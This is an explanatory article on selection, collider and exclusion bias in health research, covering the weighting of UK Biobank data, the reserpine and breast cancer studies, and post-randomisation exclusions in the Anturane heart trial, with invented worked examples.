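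| | Census | Biobank | Biobank, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Owns home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| Average age in 2011 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 56.2 |

Weighting removed 87% of the bias on average for relationships between yes-or-no characteristics, and 78% for relationships between characteristics with more values, such as age or years of education.

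This test is rather easy to pass, because the weights were built from the same characteristics whose relationships they were meant to correct. Van Alten and colleagues therefore repeated it for each relationship after removing the two characteristics involved from the model, and the weights still removed about 69% of the bias. That figure is a better guide to how well the weights will work for things the census didn't ask about, such as diet, but it may still be optimistic because the census characteristics are closely related to one another.

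Weighting makes the results less precise. In the invented study, the five people who are neither educated nor healthy now represent a quarter of the population, so one unusual person among them can change the result a good deal. The effective sample size is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 1,000² / 18,750, or about 53, so the 105 participants give about as much precision as 53 people drawn at random. (The vaccination surveys' effective sample sizes expressed a known error, whereas this one reflects only the precision lost to uneven weights.) By this formula, Biobank's 491,268 participants have an effective sample size of about 201,000. Van Alten and colleagues also calculated the loss separately for several relationships, and the effective sample size averaged 157,000, or 32% of the total, which is still far larger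 than the samples in most health surveys.

Weighting can't remove all of the bias. As in the vaccination surveys, weights can't fully correct for characteristics that the model leaves out, such as personality, which the census doesn't record. They also can't represent a group that has no volunteers. If nobody from the "neither" group had joined the invented study, there would have been no one to count 50 times. And at best, weights make the volunteers resemble the people Biobank invited, most of whom lived in or near cities.

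Researchers often try to account for differences between people by adding control variables such as age and education. Van Alten and colleagues warn that this does not replace weighting when participation is a collider.

### Genetic studies

Selection can bias genetic research too, though Munafò and colleagues had themselves argued earlier that it posed little threat there. Volunteering doesn't change anyone's genes, but genes can influence habits, and habits can influence who volunteers. Suppose that smokers and people without a degree are both less likely to join. Among those who join, the correlation between smoking and education will tend to be more positive than in the population, and so will the correlation between education and the genes that make people more likely to smoke.

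Munafò and colleagues simulated the problem on roughly the scale of Biobank, with nine million people invited and 500,000 taking part. In the simulated population, a genetic score affected one trait and had no connection with another, but both traits affected who joined. When each trait had a moderate influence on joining and the score explained 1% of the variation in the first trait, the confidence interval for the association between the score and the second trait included the true value of zero in 89 of 100 simulated studies, when it should have done so in about 95. When the traits had a stronger influence on joining and the score explained 4% of the variation, none of the intervals included zero.

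But the errors were tiny. In that last case, a person one standard deviation higher on the genetic score appeared to be 0.006 standard deviations lower on the unconnected trait. The confidence intervals excluded zero because, with half a million participants, they were very narrow. Selection is therefore a serious problem for studies that test whether a genetic link exists, but much less of one for studies that look for large effects.

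They also found a possible real case of collider bias in a study that has followed families around Bristol since the early 1990s. Among some 7,000 mothers, a genetic score for smoking was unrelated to having a degree, with an odds ratio of 1.01. The odds ratio was 1.20 in a subgroup of about 800, whom researchers had chosen because DNA samples from several ages were available. Mothers who smoked were less likely to be in that subgroup and mothers with degrees were more likely, so collider bias would raise the odds ratio. But the confidence interval for the subgroup is 1.02 to 1.41, and chance may account for part of the difference.

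Two teams have since applied weights to Biobank's genetic data. Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, based theirs on 14 characteristics of about 22,000 people in the Health Survey for England. They searched the genome for variants linked to 19 traits, with and without the weights. No variant's effect changed direction. Genetic correlations, which measure how far the same genetic differences influence two traits, changed more. With weighting, the correlation between insomnia and risk-taking rose from 0.02 to 0.31, and the one between body mass index and smoking fell from 0.27 to 0.13. But weighting made the estimates so imprecise that only 5 of the 153 pairs of traits showed a statistically significant change.

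The second team, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, applied their census weights to ten traits in *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* (2025). Variants that earlier studies had linked to a trait mostly had larger effects after weighting. The increase was 18% for alcohol consumption, 11% for years of education and 2% for height, but effects for breast cancer were 16% smaller. Weighting also raised most estimates of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that genetic differences account for. The estimate for education rose from 14.8% to 17.8%. Weighting reduced the effective sample size by 62% on average.

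The teams disagree about how weighting affects heritability estimates. Schoeler and colleagues found that it significantly changed the estimates for five traits, lowering four of them. Their estimate for body mass index dropped from 24% to 19%, whereas van Alten and colleagues' hardly moved, from 22.8% to 23.8%. Both teams analysed the same volunteers, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the weights. Van Alten and colleagues argue that theirs are better because the census reached more people than the Health Survey, which only 68% of those invited answered, and because it let them include region, one of the strongest predictors of joining. These are good reasons to prefer the census weights, but the disagreement also shows that the reliability of a weighted estimate depends on the model that produced the weights.

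Sex provides a check on how much bias remains after weighting. No known biological process makes variants outside the sex chromosomes more common in men than in women. If such variants predict sex in a study, genes probably influence volunteering differently in men and women. In Biobank they do predict it, with an apparent heritability of 1.13%, which fell only to 0.95% after van Alten and colleagues applied their weights. Schoeler and colleagues got a larger reduction, from 2.1% to 1.2% on a different scale, and the remainder could have been chance.

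### Patients of a Los Angeles health system

Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the people it invited. Collections that recruit through hospitals tend to have sicker participants, which can produce Berkson's bias. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives an invented example in which medical students look for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis. Those who use the records of 10,000 randomly chosen patients find none. Those who use only the rheumatology clinic's patients find that gout seems to protect people from rheumatoid arthritis, because either disease is enough to bring someone to the clinic.

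Pimplaskar, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication*, studied a biobank run by the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). About 105,000 of the 1.57 million eligible patients in its health system had joined. Those who joined averaged 12.8 visits a year, against 6.7 for the other patients, and had more diagnoses of every type. Seventy per cent got their primary care at UCLA, compared with 22% of the rest. Some of the selection must come from who gets asked, since 64% of the patients offered a place accepted. UCLA's records don't show who declined, so Pimplaskar and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of agreeing to join.

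They estimated each patient's chance of joining from age, whether UCLA provided primary care, how often the patient came in, and two measures of deprivation in the patient's neighbourhood. Weighting by this estimate reduced the effective sample size from 48,664 to 11,320. They then tested 1,879 previously reported links between genetic variants and diseases, and counted a link as replicated if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as first reported.

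Pimplaskar and colleagues report that weighting replicated 54% more of the known links. That figure compares the 17.8% of known links that replicated only with weights to the 11.5% that replicated only without them. Another 20.7% replicated either way, so the overall replication rate rose from 32.2% to 38.5%, an increase of about a fifth. The links gained included the well-established one between variants in the gene *PPARG* and type 2 diabetes.

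Even the smaller gain is hard to interpret. With weights, 114 links were significant in the wrong direction, compared with 3 without them. If none of the 1,879 variants had any effect, chance would produce only about 47. Pimplaskar and colleagues attribute the reversals mainly to differences between ancestry groups. Most of the earlier studies were of people of European ancestry, and the weights give more influence to people of other ancestries, in whom a variant may have a different effect. That is plausible, and 68 of the 114 already pointed the wrong way without weights, though almost none of them significantly. But the weighted calculation may also make results look more certain than they are, which would produce both extra replications and extra reversals. Because weighting cuts the effective sample size more than fourfold, the gain in replications needs checking in another biobank.

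### The argument over representative samples

Some epidemiologists think that studies of causes shouldn't try to be representative. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, accept that opinion polls and public-health work may need representative samples, but say that a scientific study should not aim for one. They compare such studies to the work of immunologists, who deliberately experiment on hamsters that are very unlike hamsters in general.

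Rothman (2014) argues in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* that a pollster extends a result from a sample to the population it came from, whereas a scientist tries to describe correctly how nature works. The scientist first needs a sound comparison, which is easier to make when the subjects differ as little as possible apart from the thing under study. This is why biologists use genetically identical mice kept in the same conditions. Rothman's human example is Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's study of smoking and death among male British doctors. Researchers applied its findings very widely, although the doctors differed from most smokers in sex, social class, nationality and much else.

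Representative samples can also be inefficient. Rothman argues that if an effect might vary with age, it is better to recruit evenly across ages than in proportion to the population. In its account of the 2013 article, *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* adds that separate studies of different age groups can reveal an effect that a single pooled sample would hide.

Part of the answer to Rothman depends on distinguishing two kinds of selection bias. In type 1, taking part is a collider, as in the invented study of education and health. The result is wrong even about the participants, since education did not harm the health of those who joined. In type 2, the result is right about the participants but wrong about the target population, because the effect varies between people and the sample's mix of people differs from the population's. Suppose that an exercise class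 lowers the risk of a fall by 10 percentage points for people who live alone and by 2 points for everyone else. If half the population lives alone, the average benefit is 6 points. If only a tenth of a trial's participants live alone, its estimate will be 2.8 points, which is correct for them.

Rothman's examples deal fairly well with type 2 bias but not with type 1. A researcher who knows that the benefit depends on living alone can recruit enough people who live alone and enough who don't, then work out the average for any population. An experimenter decides which hamsters get a treatment after choosing the hamsters, so the treatment cannot have affected which ones were chosen. But the people Biobank invited had already decided how long to stay at school and whether to smoke, and those choices affected whether they took part. Limiting a study to doctors is also different from asking for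 volunteers, because it creates type 1 bias only if smoking and health both influence which people become doctors or which doctors take part.

Rothman requires a comparison to be valid before anyone generalises from it, so type 1 bias is a failure by his standard too. The disagreement is mostly about how often volunteering causes it, and how badly. In *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, Chiolero (2026) takes a middle position. He agrees with Rothman and colleagues that a random sample is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding to apply elsewhere. He wants researchers to name the population they want to inform, measure the factors that change the size of the effect, and report how well the finding is likely to apply to that population. But he thinks researchers may have underestimated the effect of Biobank's low participation.

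Some evidence from Biobank itself supports Rothman's side. In 2020 Batty and colleagues compared the risk factors for death in Biobank with those in national health surveys and concluded that volunteer bias mattered little. In 2021 Stamatakis and colleagues weighted Biobank to match the Health Survey for England, and the links between lifestyle and death changed only slightly. Van Alten and colleagues think the surveys in these studies were too small and too unrepresentative to reveal the bias, since the 2021 weights relied on only 6,666 people. Yet when they repeated the analysis with their own census weights, most of the links between lifestyle and death again changed little.

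Physical inactivity was the exception. Without weights, participants who did no physical activity had a death rate 1.34 times that of participants who did more than 7.5 hours a week (a hazard ratio of 1.34). With weights, the ratio was 2.03, so the apparent extra risk tripled, from 34% to 103%. The published p-values imply confidence intervals of roughly 1.08 to 1.66 before weighting and 1.50 to 2.75 after it, so the size of the change is uncertain. Van Alten and colleagues could check Biobank's figures for health and employment against the census, but the census has no question about exercise, and they had no outside figure to show whether 2.03 is closer to the truth than 1.34.

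## Exclusion from one side of a comparison: reserpine and breast cancer

Researchers' choices about whom to include can distort data, as volunteers' choices did in UK Biobank. In the 1970s, a rule for excluding patients may have made reserpine, a common blood-pressure drug, look like a cause of breast cancer.

American doctors began prescribing reserpine, a drug from the rauwolfia plant, in the 1950s for psychosis and high blood pressure. In 1974 the *Lancet* published three studies of it in a single issue, by the Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program, by Armstrong, Stevens and Doll in England, and by Heinonen, Shapiro and colleagues. All three linked reserpine and its relatives to breast cancer, and some estimates put users' risk at three or four times that of other women. A link was biologically plausible, because reserpine raises the level of prolactin, the hormone that makes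 the breasts produce milk.

### How a case-control study works

All three were case-control studies, in which researchers collect people who have a disease (the cases) and people who don't but could have developed it (the controls), and compare what each group did or took in the past. Breslow, in *Case-Control Studies*, traces the design back at least to 1843, when Guy compared the jobs of men who had consumption with those of men who had other diseases. The design became famous in 1950, when three such studies linked smoking to lung cancer.

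A case-control study is attractive because it costs less than following a whole population. Suppose that 10,000 of a region's 100,000 women take a drug, and that over some years 0.3% of the users and 0.1% of the others develop a certain cancer. That is 30 cases among users and 90 among non-users. To observe this threefold difference directly, a researcher would have to follow all 100,000 women. A case-control researcher interviews the 120 cases and, say, 120 controls, about 12 of whom will be users. The odds that a case took the drug are 30 to 90 and the odds that a control did are 12 to 108. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.

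This odds ratio compares how often sick and healthy women took the drug, but patients want to know how often users and non-users fall ill. In 1951 the statistician Jerome Cornfield showed that the odds ratio is the same for both comparisons and that, if the disease is rare, it is close to the relative risk, which is the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users. When the disease is common, the two can differ widely. If 60% of users and 20% of non-users fell ill, the relative risk would be 3 but the odds ratio would be 6.

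The calculation works only if the controls took the drug about as often as the population that produced the cases. Grimes and Schulz show how much the choice of controls can matter in *Verglichen womit?* (2006), the German version of a *Lancet* article. In an early study of AIDS among gay men in San Francisco, the odds ratio for having had more than 100 sexual partners was 52 when the controls were neighbours of the cases and 2.9 when they came from a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases. The clinic's patients were much more likely than other gay men to have had many partners.

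### The link disappears

Nine more studies of reserpine appeared between 1975 and 1980, and they contradicted the first three. In *Rauwolfia derivatives and breast cancer* (1975), O'Fallon, Labarthe and Kurland compared women with breast cancer in Olmsted County, Minnesota, with women of the same age who had gallstones. The two groups differed in how many had a history of high blood pressure, which reserpine treats, so their use of the drug could differ even if it did not cause cancer. Among women with high blood pressure, the cases and controls had used reserpine at identical rates.

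Laska, Siegel and colleagues (1975), in *Matched-pairs study of reserpine use and breast cancer*, looked at psychiatric patients, more than half of whom had taken reserpine at some time during their stay in hospital. They found no significant increase in risk, however they defined a user, but with only 55 matched pairs they could easily have missed a moderate increase.

The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC (1980), reviewed thirteen case-control studies and two that had followed women over time. The estimates of relative risk ranged from 0.6 to over 3, and the best-designed studies showed little or no increase. The agency concluded that an increase in risk was unlikely but that it couldn't rule out a small one of up to about 50%.

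### Horwitz and Feinstein's explanation

Ralph Horwitz and Alvan Feinstein of Yale proposed an explanation for the link found in the first studies in their 1985 paper *Exclusion bias and the false relationship of reserpine and breast cancer*, which gave epidemiologists the term "exclusion bias". They suspected that the original researchers had excluded patients with cardiovascular disease from the controls but not from the breast cancer cases.

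An invented study shows how such a rule can create a link. It has 100 cases and 100 controls, and reserpine has no effect on cancer. In each group, 10 women take the drug, including 7 of the 40 with heart disease and 3 of the 60 without it.

| Women with heart disease | Cases: users / non-users | Controls: users / non-users | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in both groups | 10 / 90 | 10 / 90 | 1.0 |
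| Removed from the controls only | 10 / 90 | 3 / 57 | 2.1 |
| Removed from both groups | 3 / 57 | 3 / 57 | 1.0 |

Excluding 40 controls removes most of the control group's reserpine users but fewer than half of its non-users. The cases then seem unusually likely to have taken reserpine because the researcher has chosen controls who had little reason to take it.

The error is large here because the rule removes so many controls. If only 10 of them had had heart disease, and 2 of those 10 took reserpine, removing them would have raised the odds ratio to 1.14. This may be why Lubin's 1984 analysis of several sets of data on cancer deaths found quite a small bias from leaving out controls who had other diseases related to the exposure.

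### Whether exclusion explains the 1974 results

The arithmetic shows that such a rule can create a false link, but not that it created the links reported in the *Lancet*. The size of the distortion depends on how many patients the researchers reject and how many of those take reserpine. The three research teams worked separately, so they may not all have made the same mistake. The direct test would have been to count how many of the controls the original teams rejected took reserpine.

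In *Reserpine*, a family doctor's defence of the drug, Widmer (1985) says only that the design of the 1974 studies drew a series of criticisms and that better-controlled studies found no association with breast cancer. Widmer's main complaint was that older and equally weak evidence that reserpine causes depression had put doctors off the drug, even though nine months of it cost the same as one month of propranolol, a rival treatment.

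When IARC reviewed the evidence again in 1987, it had sixteen case-control studies and three that followed women over time. It cited the Yale paper but didn't adopt its explanation, and it still called the human evidence inadequate. One large new study of women who attended breast screening had found an odds ratio of 1.2 for users overall (confidence interval 0.9 to 1.8) and 4.5 for women who had used the drug for ten years or more (2.3 to 11.6). The second result comes from one subgroup of one study and could be due to chance, but the question for long-term users was less settled than the word "false" in the Yale paper's title suggests.

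The biological evidence was also mixed. According to the US National Toxicology Program, reserpine in the diet caused mammary cancer in female mice. But in a small study of women who had taken the drug for at least five years, prolactin was only about 50% higher than in women who had not, and the researchers expected that to raise the risk of breast cancer only slightly. IARC put reserpine in Group 3, for substances it cannot classify as to whether they cause cancer in people.

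### Which controls a researcher may leave out

The researchers who rejected heart patients had a sensible worry, because someone in hospital with heart disease is much more likely than most people to be on a blood-pressure drug. The standard advice, given in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies* (Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues, 1992), is to leave out controls admitted for a condition related to the drug. But a control admitted for something else, with only a history of that condition, should stay unless the researcher also removes cases with the same history. Wacholder and colleagues credit this second point to Lubin and Hartge, who wrote about the misuse of such exclusions in 1984, a year before the Yale paper.

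The distinction makes a large difference. Suppose that 10% of the women in an area have heart disease, and that 40% of those women take reserpine, compared with 4% of the others. Overall, 7.6% of women take it. The drug is again harmless, so 19 of 250 women with breast cancer take it, the same 7.6%. The hospital has 300 possible controls. Fifty were admitted for heart disease, and 20 of them take reserpine. The other 250 were admitted for unrelated reasons such as broken bones. As in the local population, 10% of them (25 women) have heart disease, and 10 of those 25 take the drug.

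| Controls | Users | Share | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 39 | 13% | 0.55 |
| Without the 50 admitted for heart disease | 19 | 7.6% | 1.0 |
| Without anyone who has heart disease | 9 of 225 | 4% | 2.0 |

With no exclusions, reserpine seems to protect women from breast cancer. Removing the women admitted for heart disease gives the correct answer, because they were far more common in the hospital than in a fair sample of the area. The 25 women admitted with broken bones were present in the right proportion, so removing them as well makes the drug look dangerous.

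Excluding too few people can also bias a comparison. A 1981 study that linked coffee to pancreatic cancer used patients with digestive disorders as controls. Wacholder and colleagues point out that some of these patients had conditions that doctors treat by cutting out coffee. The controls therefore drank less coffee than the general population, which made the cases' coffee drinking look high.

### Equal and one-sided rules

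The rule about reasons for admission seems to affect only the controls, but a researcher could apply it to everybody without excluding any cases, since they were all admitted for breast cancer rather than heart disease. The same is true when a study of cancer of the uterus leaves out women who have had a hysterectomy, because they are no longer at risk of becoming cases. A rule about medical history is different because cases have histories too, so applying it to everybody could exclude some cases.

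As in the invented study of education and health, selection multiplies the odds ratio by a factor calculated from the four groups' chances of being included. In the 100-and-100 example, applying the exclusion only to controls kept every case, 63% of the controls who didn't take reserpine and 30% of those who did. The factor is (100% × 63%) / (100% × 30%), or 2.1. When the exclusion applies to both cases and controls, each percentage appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the factor is 1.

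Exclusion works by the same arithmetic as selection in the town with back pain, but researchers have more control over whom they exclude. Biobank's researchers couldn't make people in poor health volunteer at the same rate as everyone else, but someone who writes an exclusion rule can apply it to both sides of a comparison.

Excluding a condition from both cases and controls changes what the study is about. The last row of the 100-and-100 table covers only women without heart disease, so if reserpine caused cancer only in women with heart disease, that comparison would miss it. The Minnesota study's comparison of women with high blood pressure was narrower in the same way. This narrowing is usually acceptable. *Circulating enterolactone and risk of breast cancer*, a study of a substance that gut bacteria make from plant foods, left out both cases and controls who had taken antibiotics in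 the four weeks before giving blood, so it provides little evidence about women who had just finished a course. But if the drug and the cancer both influenced who had the excluded condition, that condition would be a collider, and excluding it from both sides could by itself create a link between the drug and the cancer.

Epidemiologists disagree about how far equal restriction should go. According to Kopec and Esdaile's *Bias in case-control studies* (1990), Feinstein wanted researchers to choose subjects by the entry criteria of a randomised trial, including whether each person had a medical reason to take the drug. For reserpine, that would mean comparing only people whose doctors might have prescribed it. Kopec and Esdaile think this is unnecessary unless the reason for the prescription affects the risk of the disease or changes the drug's effect. If high blood pressure had nothing to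 do with breast cancer, researchers could safely include women with normal blood pressure among both the cases and the controls.

The model appealed to Feinstein because doctors in a trial check who is eligible before a random draw decides who gets the drug, so the entry rules cannot favour either group. A rule applied after the draw lacks this protection.

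## Exclusion after random assignment: the Anturane heart trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the treatment under test and which get an alternative, often a dummy pill called a placebo. One group may end up with a few more frail patients, but random assignment does not systematically favour either group. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, a chapter of the *Cochrane Handbook*, point out that this holds for everything that affects how patients will fare, including things nobody has measured.

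This protection lasts only while the groups stay as the lottery made them.

### Before and after the lottery

In an invented trial of 1,000 heart patients, the drug has no effect. Two hundred of the patients are frail and have a 30% chance of dying during the trial. The other 800 have a 5% chance. Random assignment puts about 100 frail patients and 400 others in each group, so about 50 people die in each.

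If the researchers exclude frail patients before random assignment, about 20 of the 400 people in each group die. The trial still gives the right answer, but it doesn't show how the treatment affects frail patients. According to Schulz and Grimes (2002), the comparison stays unbiased even if the reasons for excluding people are whimsical, though the result may then apply to a population nobody is interested in.

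Now suppose everyone enters the trial, and the drug upsets the stomachs of 40 frail patients, who stop taking it. The researchers remove them, reasoning that nobody can test a drug on people who don't take it. This removes twelve deaths from the drug group's count, so the useless drug seems to save lives. Then 40 of the healthier patients on placebo stop taking their pills because they feel well, and the researchers remove them too.

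| Patients in the analysis | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo | Apparent cut in death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | none |
| Frail patients barred before the lottery | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | none |
| Without the 40 who stopped the drug | 38 of 460 (8.3%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 17% |
| Without the 40 who stopped in each group | 38 of 460 (8.3%) | 48 of 460 (10.4%) | 21% |

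The last row has the largest error even though the two groups had equal numbers of removals, because the patients removed from one group were very different from those removed from the other. Staying in the analysis is a collider because both the drug and the patient's frailty influence it.

More patients would make the mistake more convincing. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the treatment did nothing, and by convention researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value in the third row is about 0.35, which is not significant. With 10,000 patients and the same percentages, it would be about 0.003. *Statistical Considerations in the Intent-to-Treat Principle* warns that exclusions after random assignment produce false positives, especially in large studies.

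The first row avoids the problem by counting every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. Trial researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. Schulz and Grimes state the rule as "once randomised, always analysed as assigned".

### The deaths that the Anturane trial left out

Anturane was a brand name for sulfinpyrazone, a gout drug that also acts on blood platelets. The Anturane Reinfarction Trial tested whether it would prevent deaths among people who had recently had a heart attack. Patients joined 25 to 35 days after the attack, and neither they nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug.

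The investigators published their first results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 1978, after following patients for an average of 8.4 months. The annual death rate from heart disease was 9.5% in the placebo group and 4.9% in the drug group, a reduction of 48.5% (p = 0.018). In the final report, in 1980, the reduction was 32% (p = 0.058).

Both reports covered only "eligible" patients. The investigators had randomly assigned 1,629 people, but later decided that 71 of them had never met the entry criteria and left them out. The table shows deaths from any cause.

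| Patients | Deaths on sulfinpyrazone | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the lottery | 74 of 813 (9.1%) | 89 of 816 (10.9%) |
| Judged eligible | 64 of 775 (8.3%) | 85 of 783 (10.9%) |
| Judged ineligible | 10 of 38 (26.3%) | 4 of 33 (12.1%) |

Similar numbers of patients were excluded from the two groups, but ten of the excluded patients on the drug had died, compared with four on placebo. The drug appears to cut the death rate by 24% (p = 0.07) when the 71 excluded patients are left out, but by only 17% (p = 0.20) when they are counted.

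The investigators also excluded some deaths as "non-analyzable". They left out two deaths on the drug and one on placebo because the patients had not taken their pills properly. A "7-day rule" also excluded anyone who died before completing seven days of treatment or more than seven days after stopping it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) audited the trial, and two of its officials, Robert Temple and Gordon Pledger, published the agency's critique in 1980. According to Schulz and Grimes, the auditors found that the trial's protocol, the plan written in advance, did not mention removing ineligible patients after entry, let alone ones who had died. It also did not provide for removing patients who failed to take their pills as instructed. The auditors also found placebo patients whom the investigators could have declared ineligible on similar grounds but had not. The auditors objected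 less to the 7-day rule, because the protocol included it and it made little difference.

When the auditors put the ineligible and "non-analyzable" patients back into their original groups, the reduction in cardiac deaths shrank from 32% to 21%, and the p-value rose from 0.058 to 0.16. The FDA's advisory committee announced that the manufacturer could not advertise sulfinpyrazone as preventing death in the months after a heart attack.

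The investigators then asked an independent group to review every death. The group judged that 19 of the patients who died had been ineligible (12 on the drug and 7 on placebo), whereas the investigators had counted 14. The entry criteria evidently left plenty of room for judgement.

### The case for leaving patients out

The investigators argued that patients who never met the entry criteria, or who hardly took the pills, cannot show what the drug does. Counting such patients dilutes the drug's measured effect and may hide it. The investigators wanted to know how well sulfinpyrazone worked in eligible patients who took it properly, and they thought that analysing everyone randomly assigned was a poor way to find out.

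Including people who don't have the disease can dilute a drug's measured effect. *Post-randomisation exclusions* (Fergusson, Aaron and colleagues, 2002) describes a trial of a flu drug that enrolled 629 people with flu-like symptoms, 255 of whom turned out not to have flu. The drug shortened the illness by 30% in people who had flu and by 22% in all participants.

But dilution can't explain much of the Anturane result, because the 71 patients made up only 4% of the total. If the ineligible patients on the drug had died at the same rate as those on placebo, the reduction in deaths would have fallen from 24% to about 23% with all 71 put back. It fell to 17% because ten of the ineligible patients on the drug died, instead of the four or five expected at that rate. Numbers this small could easily differ by chance. Comparing the whole groups allows for chance, but removing one group's unlucky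 patients leaves any good luck in that group in place.

A drug can still help patients who fail a trial's entry criteria. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which ran at about the same time as the Anturane trial, gave patients a drug or a placebo before a central laboratory had checked their heart traces. The laboratory could not confirm a heart attack in almost 10% of them. The protocol required the researchers to keep these patients in the analysis, and the drug helped them about as much as it helped the others.

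A treatment can affect who looks eligible for a trial. The Multicenter Investigation for the Limitation of Infarct Size, another trial of that period, tested drugs meant to limit the damage from a heart attack. Treatment had to start within hours, but confirming the diagnosis took days. The investigators kept everyone, including patients whose heart attacks were never confirmed. A drug that worked might have shrunk a small heart attack so much that the tests missed it. Excluding unconfirmed cases would then have removed the mildest heart attacks from the treated groups but not from the placebo group, making a good drug look worse.

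None of this proves that sulfinpyrazone was useless. *Sulphinpyrazone in post-myocardial infarction* reports a later Italian trial in which patients had 34 repeat heart attacks on placebo and 15 on the drug. Only nine of the 49 were fatal, too few to show whether the drug prevents deaths.

### Exclusions that can be harmless

Fergusson and colleagues accept two kinds of exclusion after random assignment. The first is of people whom staff enrolled by mistake, such as 50 patients in a trial of drugs for in-hospital cardiac arrest whose hearts had stopped before they reached the hospital. An independent committee must review every patient without knowing who got which treatment or how anyone fared, and must use only information about the patient's condition before assignment. Like the equal exclusions in case-control studies, this rule removes the same kinds of people from both groups. The Anturane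 exclusions would have failed the test, because the auditors found placebo patients who met similar grounds for removal but had stayed in the trial.

Schulz and Grimes are stricter. They want ineligible patients to stay in the trial unless eligibility is hard to establish and an outside reviewer, who does not know the assignments, judges every patient on the same information.

Fergusson and colleagues also accept excluding people who never reached the point of treatment. Their example is a trial that compared ordinary donated blood with blood filtered to remove white cells. The researchers randomised patients before their operations, and 36% then needed no transfusion. Surgeons' decisions to transfuse could hardly depend on which blood the patient would get, so removing these patients should not favour either group. Removing them made the estimate less precise in this trial, although Fergusson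 and colleagues say that such exclusions make it more precise. The odds ratio was 1.28 without those patients (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.88) and 1.15 with them (0.84 to 1.57).

The same reasoning fails in a trial of epidurals in childbirth. Some women randomly assigned to an epidural never needed one because their pain stayed bearable. Researchers can't fairly exclude them, because they can't tell which women in the other group would also have managed without one.

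For the flu trial, Fergusson and colleagues recommend a main analysis of everyone and a second analysis of confirmed cases. Doctors must prescribe a flu drug before getting a test result, so some patients will get the side effects and no benefit. In the trial, the drug caused nausea or vomiting in 19% of patients. The second analysis is reliable only if the drug doesn't affect the test. If the drug made a flu test more likely to come back negative, as a treatment might hide a small heart attack, the confirmed cases in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

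This kind of exclusion still occurs. *Colchicine in Patients With Recent Myocardial Infarction*, a review of five trials of an anti-inflammatory drug, raised concerns about one with 451 patients. That trial's researchers gave the first dose before a procedure to reopen a blocked artery, then analysed only the patients whose procedure had succeeded. They reported initial health only for those patients, so the reviewers could not tell whether the exclusion had unbalanced the groups.

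### Patients who don't take the treatment

People who stop taking a drug differ from those who continue, even when the drug is a placebo. The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial of drugs for men with a previous heart attack, showed this in 1980. Among men on placebo, 15% of those who took most of their pills died within five years, compared with 28% of those who did not. The pills were inert, so the difference must have come from the men themselves. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, mentions this "healthy adherers bias" as a reason not to exclude patients who don't follow their assigned treatment.

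Researchers commonly drop or move such patients in two ways. A "per-protocol" analysis keeps only people who followed the plan, and an "as-treated" analysis groups people by what they actually took. Higgins and colleagues warn that both may be seriously biased, because a patient's health can influence whether they take the treatment.

They also recognise that intention-to-treat analysis answers only one of two reasonable questions. It measures what happens when doctors prescribe a drug, including to people who don't take it, which is what a health service needs to know when deciding whether to offer the drug. A patient who intends to take every pill wants to know the effect of taking it.

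Critics therefore complain that intention-to-treat analysis is too cautious and can miss treatments that work. But it can err the other way in trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. Patients who don't take their assigned drug properly make the two drugs look alike, which favours the conclusion the researchers hope for. Reporting a per-protocol analysis as well is useful in these trials.

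A better way to answer the patient's question is to keep all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to. Researchers take the difference in outcomes between the full groups and divide it by the share of the treatment group that took the treatment. In the invented trial, if the 40 frail patients had never taken the drug, that share would be 92%. The difference between the full groups is zero, and dividing it by 0.92 still gives zero, which is correct. This estimate, called the "complier average causal effect", assumes that being offered a treatment has no effect on people who don't take it. In this simple form, it also assumes that nobody in the other group gets the treatment.

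### How often, and how much it matters

Exclusions are common. Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues (2009), in *The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials*, examined 167 trials of treatments for arthritis pain in the hip or knee. In 39 of them, researchers clearly analysed every patient. In the rest, they left patients out or did not make clear whether they had. The typical trial with exclusions left out about 7% of its patients.

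Researchers often don't say why they excluded participants. Cozzolino, Abraha and colleagues, in *Differences in the characteristics of exclusions in randomised trials*, looked at 310 trials. They found exclusions without a stated reason in 20% of those that reported a standard intention-to-treat analysis and 27% of those that reported a modified one. Other researchers don't mention exclusions. Schulz and Grimes say that trials with no apparent exclusions have tended to be worse in other ways than trials that report some, so a careless reader may put more trust in the worse trials.

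Three comparisons give some idea of the size of the distortion.

| Comparison | Trials | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Nüesch and colleagues: trials with exclusions against trials without | 167 | Benefit larger by 0.13 standard deviations (from 0.04 smaller to 0.29 larger) |
| Abraha and colleagues: modified against standard intention-to-treat trials | 310, including 108 of neither kind | Ratio of odds ratios 0.83 (0.71 to 0.96) |
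| Mostazir and colleagues: per-protocol against intention-to-treat results of the same trials | 156 | Effect 2% larger (0% to 4%) |

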